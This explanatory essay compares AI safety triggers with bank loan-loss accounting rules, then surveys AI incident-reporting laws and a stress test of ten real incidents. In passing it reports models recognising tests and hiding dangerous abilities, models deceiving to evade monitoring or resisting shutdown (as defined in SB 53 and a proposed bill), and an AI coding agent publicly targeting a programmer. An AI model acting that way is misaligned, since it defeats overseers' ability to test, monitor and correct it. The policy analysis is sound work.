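# Should AI safety interventions trigger on observed harm or on modeled expected harm?

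## What a trigger is, in bank accounting and in AI safety

In AI safety, a trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a named party to take a named action. Companies that develop general-purpose AI (systems that can write software, answer questions about chemistry or work through long tasks on a computer) have written triggers into their policies, and a few governments have started to write them into law. Whoever drafts a trigger must decide whether it requires action once harm has occurred or once someone forecasts harm.

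The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their dangers comes in slowly, so a policymaker who acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Whoever sets a trigger still faces this dilemma but has to choose in advance which mistake to risk, ideally before a particular product and its revenue are at stake.

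Banks have worked under both kinds of trigger. Accounting rules set when a bank must allow in its accounts for loans that borrowers will not repay. Under the older rules, a bank waited for evidence that a loss had occurred. Since 2018 under the international rules, and since 2020 for the larger listed banks in the United States, a bank must also allow for losses that it forecasts. The switch covered whole banking systems, and economists could compare accounts and lending before and after it. AI triggers are only a few years old and have no comparable record.

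### Three triggers for AI

An incident-based trigger requires that harm or a near miss has already occurred. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a law might require a developer to notify a regulator within a fixed number of days after criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital's staff had caught the intruders in time, the event would have been a near miss, and the law would have to state whether near misses count. The usual definitions are narrower. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which AI has caused direct or indirect harm, which excludes near misses.

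A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Developers test for the ability, usually before they release a model, and the threshold applies if the tests show the ability or fail to rule it out. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards, without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Inconclusive tests favour release if a threshold requires proof of danger, but caution if it requires proof of safety. Such tests are common and may become more so. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

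A risk-model trigger applies when the estimated probability and severity of harm pass a set limit. A hypothetical rule might bar the release of any model that analysts think has more than a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. The analysts would have to estimate how many people might try to misuse the model, how many of them would succeed because of it, and how much damage each success would do. Because the model's ability is only one input, a very capable model that only a few vetted laboratories can use might stay under the limit, while a weaker one with a billion users might exceed it.

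The field uses its terms loosely. The report by Bengio and colleagues uses "risk threshold" for any limit, in numbers or in words, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and sets off specific actions. The limit can be based on a model's abilities, its reach or the computing power behind it, so the term also covers capability thresholds. Capability and risk thresholds are still worth distinguishing, because a developer can observe, at least in part, what a model can do in a test but has to estimate the harm it would do in the world.

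Most AI triggers so far appear in safety frameworks, policies in which developers publish their thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Several of these frameworks contain "if-then commitments", under which the company will take given precautions if a model reaches a given level of ability.

The action a trigger requires needs as much care as the trigger itself. A developer may only have to file a report, or may have to add safeguards, delay a release, or withdraw a model that people already use. Any of these actions can follow any of the triggers, and a good part of the disagreement about acting early is about the action. Someone who thinks forecasts are far too unreliable to justify withdrawing a product may still accept a forecast as grounds for requiring the developer to notify a regulator. Equally, a trigger that comes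 only after people have been hurt may require nothing more than filling in a form.

Under most safety frameworks, the developer decides whether the trigger condition holds. Bengio and colleagues find no established way for anyone else to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Banks also make this judgment about their own loans, but auditors and supervisors check their work.

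### Provisions and bank capital

Every year, some borrowers fail to repay their loans. A bank cannot know what it will lose in a particular year, but it can forecast the average. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on common standards, treats this average as a cost of doing business. The bank covers it partly through the interest it charges and partly through provisions, which are amounts it deducts from profit to cover loan losses. When a bank makes a provision, it lowers the value of the loans on its books and reports a smaller profit or a loss, but no cash leaves the bank.

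Actual losses vary around the average, and in a bad year they can far exceed it. For those years a bank needs capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses beyond those already provided for. Owners would rather hold less capital, because money held as a buffer earns them little, so regulators set a minimum. A bank's capital headroom is the capital it holds above this regulatory requirement.

Suppose a bank has lent 100 million euros, 90 million from depositors and 10 million from its owners, and its regulator requires 8 million of capital. Its headroom is 2 million. If the bank makes a provision of 1 million, then, ignoring taxes and other income, its capital falls to 9 million and its headroom to 1 million, even if every borrower is still paying on time. The bank now has less room for further losses, and to restore it, the bank must raise money from investors, keep profits it would have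 paid out as dividends, or lend less.

This is how a bookkeeping rule comes to affect people who never read a bank's accounts. The effect is partly a by-product of how the institutions are set up. *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (Du, Pramor and colleagues, 2021) explains that accounting standard-setters write for investors and lenders who want useful information, whereas bank regulators want safe banks and a stable financial system, and use the accounting figures as inputs to their own requirements. The accounting rule alone only requires a bank to record a number, which constrains the bank because of the capital requirement.

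### The incurred-loss rule

Under an incurred-loss rule, a bank may make a provision only after evidence that a loss event has occurred. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 39*, the international version of this rule, required objective evidence of an event that took place after the bank made the loan, and the event had to have an effect on future payments that the bank could reliably estimate. Losses that a bank expected from future events stayed out of the accounts, "no matter how likely".

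Events short of default also counted. The standard's list included serious financial difficulty for the borrower, a missed payment, a concession the lender would not otherwise have made, and probable bankruptcy. It also covered groups of loans, so rising unemployment in a region, or falling house prices, could justify a provision before the bank knew which borrowers would fail. A credit rating downgrade was not enough by itself. On paper, a bank could therefore act some time before default, but only if it could point to something that had already happened.

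IAS 39's strict demand for evidence limited firms' ability to build hidden reserves, according to *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2014), a staff summary from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the international rules. A bank that can make provisions for any loss it fears can set aside too much in a good year and release the surplus in a bad one, making its profits look smoother to shareholders than they were. The demand for evidence curbed this practice but let banks postpone losses. IAS 39 did not tell banks to wait for an actual default, but they often did. The American rule of the time also limited provisions to losses already incurred and required that the loss be "probable". After the banking crisis of 2007–09, critics faulted both rules for provisions that came too late and were too small.

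### Expected-loss rules: IFRS 9 and CECL

An expected-loss rule requires provisions for the losses a bank forecasts. The arithmetic behind it is short:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

The Basel Committee calculates a portfolio's expected loss by multiplying the proportion of borrowers who might default within a year by the amount they would owe at default and by the percentage of that amount the bank would fail to recover. All three terms are estimates. The amount owed can grow before default if the borrower draws further on a credit line, and the share lost depends on the collateral and what the bank can sell it for. The formula doesn't specify how far ahead the bank must look, and the two standards that replaced the incurred-loss rules differ on this.

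IFRS 9, the international standard, took effect in 2018 and sorts loans into three stages. Stage 1 holds sound loans, including every ordinary new loan, and for these the bank provides for 12-month expected losses. This means the entire loss that a default would cause, weighted by the probability of default within twelve months, rather than the payments the bank expects borrowers to miss over the coming year.

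A loan moves to stage 2 when its credit risk has risen significantly since the bank made it, and the provision must then cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life. *IFRS 9 and expected loss provisioning* (2017), a briefing from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that the bank looks at the change in the probability of default, not the size of the expected loss. A loan that was risky from its first day can therefore remain in stage 1, while a loan that started out safer and has deteriorated moves to stage 2, unless its risk is still low in absolute terms. IFRS 9 does not prescribe how large a rise counts as significant, but once a payment is more than 30 days late, the bank must presume a significant rise unless it can show otherwise.

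Stage 3 is for loans already impaired. The provision still covers lifetime losses, but the bank may now count interest only on the part of the loan it expects to recover. The IASB illustrates the sequence with a portfolio of home loans that all begin in stage 1. When the bank learns that one region of the country is in economic trouble, it moves the loans in that region to stage 2. Later, when it can identify the particular borrowers who have defaulted or are about to, it moves their loans to stage 3.

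Although the aim is to look ahead, a lender at first provides for only twelve-month expected losses. The IASB reasons that the lender already charges, through the interest rate, for the risk it sees on the first day, so recording the lifetime loss at once would ignore that interest. On this view, a lender suffers an economic loss only when the outlook becomes worse than the one it priced in, and the move to stage 2 marks that moment.

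After failing to agree on a common rule with the IASB, the American standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, issued its own in 2016, known as CECL (current expected credit losses). Under CECL, a bank provides for lifetime losses from the day it makes a loan, whatever the loan's quality. Abad, Ikeda and Suarez (2025), in *From Incurred to Expected Loss*, compare the two rules by horizon: IFRS 9 covers one year for loans in stage 1 and the remaining life of the loan in stages 2 and 3, while CECL covers the remaining life of every loan. The bank bases its estimate on past losses, current conditions and "reasonable and supportable" forecasts, and uses its historical loss rates for years too distant to forecast. CECL changes when the cost of bad loans reduces a bank's profit, but the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions on the New Accounting Standard on Financial Instruments*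 stresses that it does not change the total that banks eventually write off.

### One loan under the three rules

In this example, a bank lends 1,000 euros, which the borrower must repay in full after five years. Each year, a borrower who has not yet defaulted has a 1% probability of doing so, and a default costs the bank 40% of the amount owed, or 400 euros. For simplicity, the calculation excludes interest and the usual discounting of future losses to their present value.

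On the first day, the provision under the incurred-loss rule is zero, since nothing has happened. IFRS 9 puts the loan in stage 1, where the provision covers expected losses from defaults in the next year: 1% × 40% × 1,000 = 4 euros. Under CECL, the provision covers all five years. The borrower has a 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, chance of getting through them without defaulting, which leaves a 4.9% chance of losing 400 euros, an expected loss of about 19.6 euros. This is slightly less than five times 4 euros because the loan can default only once.

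If the borrower defaults a few months later, before the bank has revised its estimate, the bank expects to lose 400 euros. Each rule then requires the bank to raise the provision to that amount.

| Rule | Provision at the start | Provision at default | Added at default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred loss (IAS 39) | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| IFRS 9, stage 1 | 4 | 400 | 396 |
| CECL | about 19.6 | 400 | about 380.4 |

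Even under CECL, the bank had provisioned for less than a twentieth of the loss on the one loan that fails. Provisions work across a portfolio, where the small sums set aside for loans that borrowers repay help cover the losses on the few that default. A hundred thousand loans like this one would make up the whole loan book of the bank with 100 million euros of lending. In an ordinary first year, about a thousand of them default and cost the bank 400,000 euros, which equals the total stage 1 provisions. The CECL provisions come to about 1.96 million euros on the first day, almost as much as the bank's headroom of 2 million.

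Under expected-loss rules, provisions also change when forecasts change. Suppose that a week after making the loans, the bank doubles its estimate of the yearly default probability to 2%, though every borrower is still paying. If the bank leaves the loans in stage 1, the provision on each rises from 4 to 8 euros (it would be far larger in stage 2). Under CECL, it rises from 19.6 to about 38.4 euros. The incurred-loss provision stays at zero unless the bank can point to an event that led to the higher estimate.

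### Procyclicality, discretion and cliffs

A rule is procyclical if it tends to amplify booms and downturns, for instance by reducing banks' capital in a recession so that they lend less and deepen the recession. Du and colleagues caution that a rise in provisions during a recession doesn't prove a rule is procyclical, because more borrowers default in bad times and accurate accounts reflect that.

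Management discretion is a regulated firm's freedom to choose the estimates that determine whether it has met a trigger. CECL allows wide discretion. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses* says the estimates involve "a high degree of management judgment", and the standard does not prescribe a method or a minimum period for the forecast.

A cliff effect is a large jump in what a rule requires when a small change pushes a case across a threshold. The best-known example in bank accounting is the move from stage 1 to stage 2 of IFRS 9, which extends the provision's horizon from one year to the life of the loan.

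Each of the AI triggers has a rough counterpart among the accounting rules.

| AI trigger | Closest accounting rule | Ground for the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-based trigger | Incurred-loss rule (IAS 39) | Nobody has to act until an event has occurred |
| Capability threshold | Move from stage 1 to stage 2 of IFRS 9 | A warning sign brings stronger requirements before any loss |
| Risk-model trigger | Expected-loss rules, above all CECL | The obligation depends on estimated probability and severity |

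The likeness is a working assumption that later sections test, and it is loose in the last row. CECL has no limit for an estimate to cross. A bank must hold a provision from the day it lends, and the amount rises and falls with the forecast. The Federal Reserve therefore describes the new standard as eliminating the old triggers. A risk-model trigger for AI, at least in its simplest form, requires no action when the estimate is just under the limit and the full response when it is just over. It therefore combines CECL's dependence on forecasts with an abrupt jump like the one in IFRS 9.

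## The banking crisis of 2007–09: provisions made only after losses

Accountants used the incurred-loss rule, which looks careless in hindsight, to limit managers' freedom to smooth reported earnings. A bank's loan-loss reserve consists of past provisions it has not yet used. If managers can add to the reserve whenever they feel uneasy, they can also add to it when profits are high and draw on it when profits fall, so shareholders see steady earnings while the business gets worse. Requiring evidence of a loss gives auditors something they can check, such as a missed payment or a bankruptcy filing, rather than a banker's unease.

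### SunTrust's reserves

American regulators fought over this reasoning in November 1998. SunTrust, an Atlanta bank with $60.7 billion in assets, wanted to buy a competitor for about $7.5 billion. It needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed American companies tell investors, to clear the documents for a shareholder vote. The SEC held them up for several weeks because it thought SunTrust had set aside too much for bad loans. SunTrust gave in, according to American Banker's *SunTrust Yields In Tug-of-War With SEC Over Loss Reserves*. It cut its provisions for 1994 to 1996 by a total of $100 million, which reduced the reserve from $766 million to $666 million and raised its reported after-tax profit for the three years by $61 million. The bank maintained that it had followed the rules. Its reserve in September was 1.79% of loans, slightly below the industry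 average of 1.82%.

Bank supervisors were alarmed, and two of them, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, wrote to the SEC urging "extreme caution" before it forced any bank to reduce its reserves, American Banker's *OCC and Fed Join Forces To Curb SEC Campaign* reported. Later that month, the SEC and four banking agencies agreed that reserves should be "prudent, conservative, but not excessive", but the SEC's *Joint Interagency Statement* (1998) did not specify how much was excessive.

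The SEC defended its position before Congress in *Testimony of Harvey J. Goldschmid, General Counsel U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1999). Goldschmid denied that the SEC wanted low reserves and said that its staff also questioned reserves that looked too small. The SEC objected to padding because a bank that pads its reserve in good years can absorb the first losses of a bad year without showing them, so investors, directors and supervisors learn late that its loans have deteriorated. Goldschmid pointed to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let lenders depart from standard accounting and insolvent lenders appeared solvent.

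The testimony also distinguishes the purpose of reserves from that of capital. A reserve of $2 against $100 of loans means that the bank expects, on the facts to date, to collect $98. Capital is the cushion against losses that may come later. On this view, a supervisor who wants a larger cushion should ask for more capital and leave the profit figures alone. The position is coherent, but it protects banks only if supervisors do ask for more capital during a boom.

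The dispute affected more banks than SunTrust. *Loan Loss Reserves, Accounting Constraints, and Bank Ownership Structure* (Balla and Rose, 2011) compared publicly held banks, which answer to the SEC, with privately held ones, and found that the publicly held banks set aside less for loan losses after the decision.

### From low reserves to less lending

John Dugan, who supervised America's national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, said in the speech *Loan Loss Provisioning and Pro-cyclicality* (2009) that banks' reserves shrank relative to their loans during the boom, even though banks were earning record profits and many people expected a downturn. He attributed this partly to complacent bankers who did not want to reduce current profits because of pessimistic forecasts, and partly to the way banks proved that a loss had occurred. The easiest evidence to use was a bank's own record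 of past losses, which looked better the longer the boom lasted. When bankers could not document a larger figure, some auditors pressed them to reduce their provisions, or even to release part of the reserve and count it as profit.

The evidence that the rule required therefore became scarce while the danger was growing. Dugan was not neutral, and he conceded some truth in the joke that regulators never think a reserve is large enough. But SunTrust's experience fits his account.

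When borrowers began to default in large numbers, banks had to raise their provisions quickly. American banks had put about 5% to 10% of their operating revenue into provisions from 2000 to 2007. In 2008 the share reached 25%, according to the Financial Stability Forum's *Report of the FSF Working Group on Provisioning* (2009). Falling revenue explains some of the jump. Behn and Couaillier report in *Same same but different*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, that aggregate provisioning ratios quadrupled during the crisis.

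The timing of provisions can matter even though a bank eventually loses the same amount on the same loans. The bank in the earlier example has 100 million euros of loans, 10 million of capital and a capital requirement of 8 million. If it earns 1 million a year before provisions and pays out all its reported profit as dividends, then after three good years without provisions it has paid its owners 3 million and still has 2 million of headroom. In the fourth year it loses 3 million on its loans. Income covers 1 million of the loss, and the other 2 million comes out of capital, which uses up the headroom.

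If the bank had set aside half a million in provisions in each good year, it would have paid its owners only 1.5 million, and the reserve would have covered half the loss. Income would have covered another million, leaving headroom of 1.5 million. The whole difference is money that the owners did not take out. If the bank had kept all its profits, its capital at the end of the fourth year would have been the same with or without the early provisions. Early provisions strengthen a bank to the extent that they limit dividends or new lending in good years.

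In a recession, investors are wary of buying new shares in a bank, especially if they suspect it has more losses to report. A bank that has lost its headroom is therefore likely to lend less. If many banks do this at once, firms and households lose access to credit, more of them default, and the banks need still more provisions.

### The diagnosis of April 2009

The Financial Stability Forum, a body of national authorities and international regulators, blamed provisioning practice for part of this spiral. It wrote in *Addressing Procyclicality in the Financial System* (2009) that earlier recognition of loan losses "could have dampened cyclical moves in the current crisis". Later writers summarized this criticism as "too little, too late".

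The Forum was more cautious. Its working group on provisioning, which Dugan co-chaired, had met three times and relied mainly on what it called anecdotal evidence from conversations with investors, auditors and banks. The group described how provisions could affect profits, then capital, and then lending, but wrote that the size of any such effect "is unknown".

The Financial Stability Forum thought the rule was only part of the problem. It concluded that the international and American rules were essentially the same and that both left considerable room for judgement, which banks had not always used. For example, a bank that had relaxed its lending standards could raise its provisions for that reason, before the losses appeared in its own records. The Forum therefore asked the standard-setters first to remind banks and auditors that the existing rules required judgement, and then to reconsider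 the rules, with expected-loss provisioning among the alternatives. It also found a disincentive in the capital rules. Under the simpler of the two main methods for calculating required capital, reserves counted as capital only up to 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank near this cap had less reason to add to them.

G20 leaders met in London on 2 April 2009, the day the Forum reported. Their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) called on standard-setters to act by the end of that year and to base provisions on "a broader range of credit information". Banks began to apply the replacement rules nine years later under the international standard and eleven years later in the United States.

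### Did slower banks cut lending more?

If late provisions made the fall in lending worse, the banks that recognised losses latest should have cut lending most. *Do delays in expected loss recognition affect banks' willingness to lend?* (Beatty and Liao, 2011) tested this on American banks, which all followed the same rule but recognised losses at different speeds. Beatty and Liao inferred each bank's speed from how well a statistical model fitted its provisions. They counted a bank as prompt if current and future changes in problem loans helped to explain its provisions, and as slow if past changes explained nearly all of them.

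Lending fell less in recessions at banks that made provisions promptly, and it depended less on how much capital they had. These banks had also built up more capital, measured before provisions, in the good years. Beatty and Liao found no link between capital ratios and procyclical lending for the period before American regulators introduced formal capital requirements in the 1980s. One would expect this if late provisions reduce lending mainly by pushing banks towards a regulatory minimum.

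*Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks*, a 2015 paper by Bushman and Williams, also used differences in how American banks applied the rule. A bank that delays recognising losses enters a recession with a backlog, so its reserve must cover those losses as well as new defaults. The paper linked delay to capital shortages in downturns and to less liquid trading in the bank's shares, which makes new capital more expensive. Banks that delayed were also more likely to shrink. Bushman and Williams's 2012 paper linked discretion over provisions to weaker market discipline on the risks banks take, which gives some support to the SEC's earlier concern.

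These studies compare banks that chose to provision slowly or promptly under the same rule, so they cannot show directly what a different rule would do. Domikowsky, Foos and Pramor (2015) partly addressed this by comparing countries with different rules. They used World Bank surveys of provisioning rules, which covered up to 150 countries in four rounds between 2000 and 2012, and found that banks under more backward-looking rules cut lending much more in downturns. The result held after they controlled for loan demand, but countries with different provisioning rules are likely to differ in other ways too.

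*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions*, a review of this literature by Basel Committee researchers, concluded that direct evidence of a causal link was limited. Cautious managers may both recognise losses early and lend in ways that hold up better in a recession, in which case the early provisions reflect good management. Firms also want fewer loans in a recession, so a study that measures only total lending cannot easily distinguish banks' refusals from weaker demand. Of the 37 empirical papers that the researchers tabulated, only 14 analysed lending. They found one study that convincingly separated supply from demand, and it concerns Spain, which had its own system of provisions.

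The association between delayed provisions and lending cuts therefore looks solid, but it remains uncertain how much the delay contributed to the cuts. None of this work shows how much milder the 2008 recession would have been under another accounting rule.

### How much of the delay came from the rule

If the incurred-loss rule was the main thing holding banks back, they should have been more open about expected losses where it did not apply. Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2021) examined two kinds of disclosure by American banks that did not depend on whether a loss had already been incurred. Banks had to state the fair value of their loans in the footnotes to their accounts, and they could report important news at any time in a separate filing to the SEC. A bank that expected heavy losses in 2007 or 2008 could have told investors by either route, but banks' fair-value figures and filings generally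 gave little sign of losses beyond those the rule already required them to report.

The European evidence is similar. When the ECB examined large banks' loan books in 2014 using its own reading of the incurred-loss rule, it still found that the banks had significantly under-reported their losses. Bischof and colleagues suggest that managers had incentives to delay recognizing losses, including bonuses tied to earnings, fear for their jobs, and pressure from markets and regulators. Behn and Couaillier cite Huizinga and Laeven (2012) as also concluding that banks' discretion over their accounts contributed to the delay.

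*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* notes that both pieces of evidence could have an innocent explanation. Managers may have stayed silent because they did not see the losses coming, and the ECB may have read the rule more strictly than an ordinary auditor would. But the paper also cites evidence that American banks made smaller provisions when their capital was low, which is hard to explain by optimism alone.

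Dugan and Bischof can both be right, because much of their evidence concerns different phases. During the boom, a banker who wanted a larger reserve might have had no losses to point to, and the SunTrust case had shown that the SEC could object. Once house prices were falling and borrowers were missing payments, the rule allowed provisions, but many managers still put them off. An expected-loss rule lets banks make provisions before losses appear, but it doesn't stop managers from delaying them. It may even make delay worse by giving managers more estimates to choose, which is why their behaviour after the reform matters.

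### Observed harm as a trigger

The first weakness applies to any trigger that measures danger by past harm. Years without losses lowered banks' reserves, whether the loans were sound or the economy had merely been strong. Similarly, a year without a serious AI accident may mean that the safeguards work or that nobody has yet tried hard to defeat them. Such a trigger also requires the firm to act at a bad time, when it is already paying for the harm.

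The second weakness is that incident-based triggers also depend on judgment, though their supporters often favour them because an event seems to be a plain fact and a forecast an opinion. Banks had to decide which of their own loans had gone bad, and each such decision cost them money. An AI developer that must judge whether its model contributed to a cyberattack is in a similar position, with fewer outsiders able to check the answer.

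The incurred-loss rule required banks to make provisions after a loss event and forbade them to do so before one. A law that requires an AI developer to act after an incident does not normally stop it from acting earlier, so this part of the banks' failure need not recur with AI. If such a law fails, it will be because developers did no more than it required, or were slow to admit that an incident had happened.

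## AI incident laws: action after something has gone wrong

California and the European Union now require AI developers to report serious incidents, and a bill in the US Congress would let the federal government shut down a model after such an incident. All of these rules include a 15-day deadline, but they differ in how much harm must occur before anyone has to act and in whether the government can do more than review the report.

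### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer of such a model must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

- theft or alteration of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or unauthorized access to them, if death or injury results
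- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of the model, if it causes death or injury
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The second kind has a high threshold. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident in which the model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

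Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to restrict the model. The penalty clause covers only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

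### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act counts much smaller harms, including a single death, regardless of what the AI system was doing at the time. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's current text, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

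*Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The company that provides the system must report a serious incident to the national authority that checks products on the market as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, people in several member states.

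The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. The national authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures" under the EU's market surveillance law, which provides for the withdrawal or recall of products that present a serious risk.

These rules apply to almost nothing yet, because amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

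Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the procedure. Developers submit a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases.

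Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a developer to limit the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". An incident report might give the Commission a reason to use this power, but the article does not require an incident, and the Commission is not obliged to act however much harm occurs.

### A proposed power to shut models down

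The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to suspend or shut down their AI systems, and would require them to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company that operates them earns at least $500 million a year from them.

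One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory test would not allow the government to use the new power.

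Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but doing so does not suspend the order. It can also go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill defines loss of control so broadly that, read literally, it covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That could include a coding assistant taking a harmless shortcut. The Secretary might receive many reports and would have to decide which mattered. As with the Commission's power, the wording is "may", so an incident would permit a shutdown but not require one.

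| Rule | Deadline for the report | Least harm that counts | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None for some deception by the model; otherwise at least one injury, and far more in some cases | Review the report and pass it on |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15, 10 or 2 days | None for some breaches of law; otherwise serious harm | Take measures within seven days, up to withdrawal or recall |
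| EU AI Act, advanced general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall, with or without an incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | None for loss of control, concealment or resisting shutdown; otherwise 10 deaths or $100 million | Order suspension or shutdown |

### A stress test on ten incidents

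To see how well such definitions cope with real events, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, first wrote a procedure of their own for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on the AI laws and on the rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and computer failures at banks. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

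1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Is it one of a few events that need an immediate response whatever the harm so far, namely help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should treat them as one?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
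6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident to other governments, issues an alert so that they can share information, or discards it.

The team applied the procedure to ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether it would have led to escalation, which criterion would have triggered it, and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected or the data the developer held, to see when the outcome changed.

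Five of the ten led to escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, thousands of users used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of people, some of them minors, without their consent. The third was psychological harm among chatbot users. The other two were Russian influence operations. One spread AI-written fake news, and the other planted propaganda on websites so that AI models would learn from it.

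Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

The procedure excluded the last three cases. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets fell under the military exclusion. In the last case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The assessors reasoned that AI could have given a warning but had not caused the attack.

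The new procedure worked for the Grok images because it let the team group them. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 images an hour. The team rated a single image 2 or 3 for severity and the whole pattern 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related ones, and the AI Act has no working method for this either. EU banks, by contrast, must combine computer failures that share a root cause when deciding whether to report them.

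The paper is not quite consistent about severity. It reports that grouping raised both the Grok case and the psychological harm to the escalation level, but also that neither reached level 4 in any one harm category when the team applied its numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. The escalation therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

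Another weakness is that no single organization has all the relevant data. A developer may discover that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them, while the police who investigate a later attack may not know about the theft. Under SB 53, the theft counts as an incident only once someone has died or been injured. This gap is wider than Gomez and colleagues describe, because they quote the definition in the law's whistleblower chapter, which also covers property damage, rather than the narrower one for incident reports. Data is also split between developers, each of which sees only its own users. Even pooling their records would not have exposed the Russian fake-news campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media audits uncovered.

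The psychological harm is hard to describe as an incident because it has no starting date and no moment of resolution. OpenAI reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Counting this as an incident would leave the trigger permanently met and soon meaningless, but if it isn't counted, regulators never hear of it. The paper recommends a method that banks use for fraud, which is to measure the usual rate, set a tolerance, and act when losses exceed it. For AI, this would require developers to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously, and they do not yet do either.

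Some legal tests are also hard to apply under time pressure. An engineer who has two weeks to file a report cannot easily tell whether a malfunction infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's numerical thresholds are clearer, but they leave out moderate harm, such as a data breach that causes lasting distress to 10,000 people.

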